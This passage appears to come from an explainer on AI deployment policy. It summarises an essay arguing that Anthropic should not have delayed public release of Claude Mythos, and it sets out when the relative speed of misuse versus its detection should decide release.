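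*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, makes a broader case against waiting. Anthropic had been using the first version of Claude Mythos internally since 24 February without releasing it publicly. The essay tentatively argues that the company should have released it soon after training, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and the delay was harmful in several ways. While the public waits, a company can use its best model to build an even better one. The growing gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less time to understand what AI can do. A public release also lets more defenders protect themselves and gives outside safety researchers a better model to study. According to the essay, giving access only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of these benefits.

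The case for waiting is strongest in the first few months. A release soon after training would have given attackers Mythos while most of the flaws it could find were still unpatched. Even in late May, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. The essay's author accepts that delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the near term, but considers the medium-term effect unclear. The author also concedes that public release could speed up other companies' AI research, which may be its biggest drawback.

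The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different dangers. An attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw within hours, whereas power builds up inside a company over months or years. Time to harm, as used here, measures only misuse by outsiders, so a developer that looked only at relative speed could keep extending a delay without noticing that it had created a danger of concentrated power.

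The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model. Anthropic has done only part of this. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, but it waits only 14 days before using one in AI development. Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. That is a good reason to wait for better safeguards, but it doesn't address the power the company gains in the meantime.

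### When relative speed is decisive

Relative speed should decide whether a developer can release a model and rely on detection if all of the following are true:

- the release gives misusers substantially more than they could get from substitutes;
- the worst plausible harm is serious, but society could tolerate an occasional late detection;
- the developer has usable estimates of both delays and of how much misuse nobody detects;
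- someone can stop the misuse after detecting it, and the developer can withdraw the model;
- fear of punishment doesn't already deter most misusers;
- a delay would not cost more than the harm it prevented.

A hosted model that could help run influence operations comes close to meeting these conditions when the operators have to build their own audience.

When one of the conditions fails, relative speed is only one factor in the decision. If substitutes already offer the same ability under equally weak monitoring, even a very fast harm is a poor reason to withhold the model. If a single successful attempt could kill thousands of people, a short average time to detection is not enough to justify release.
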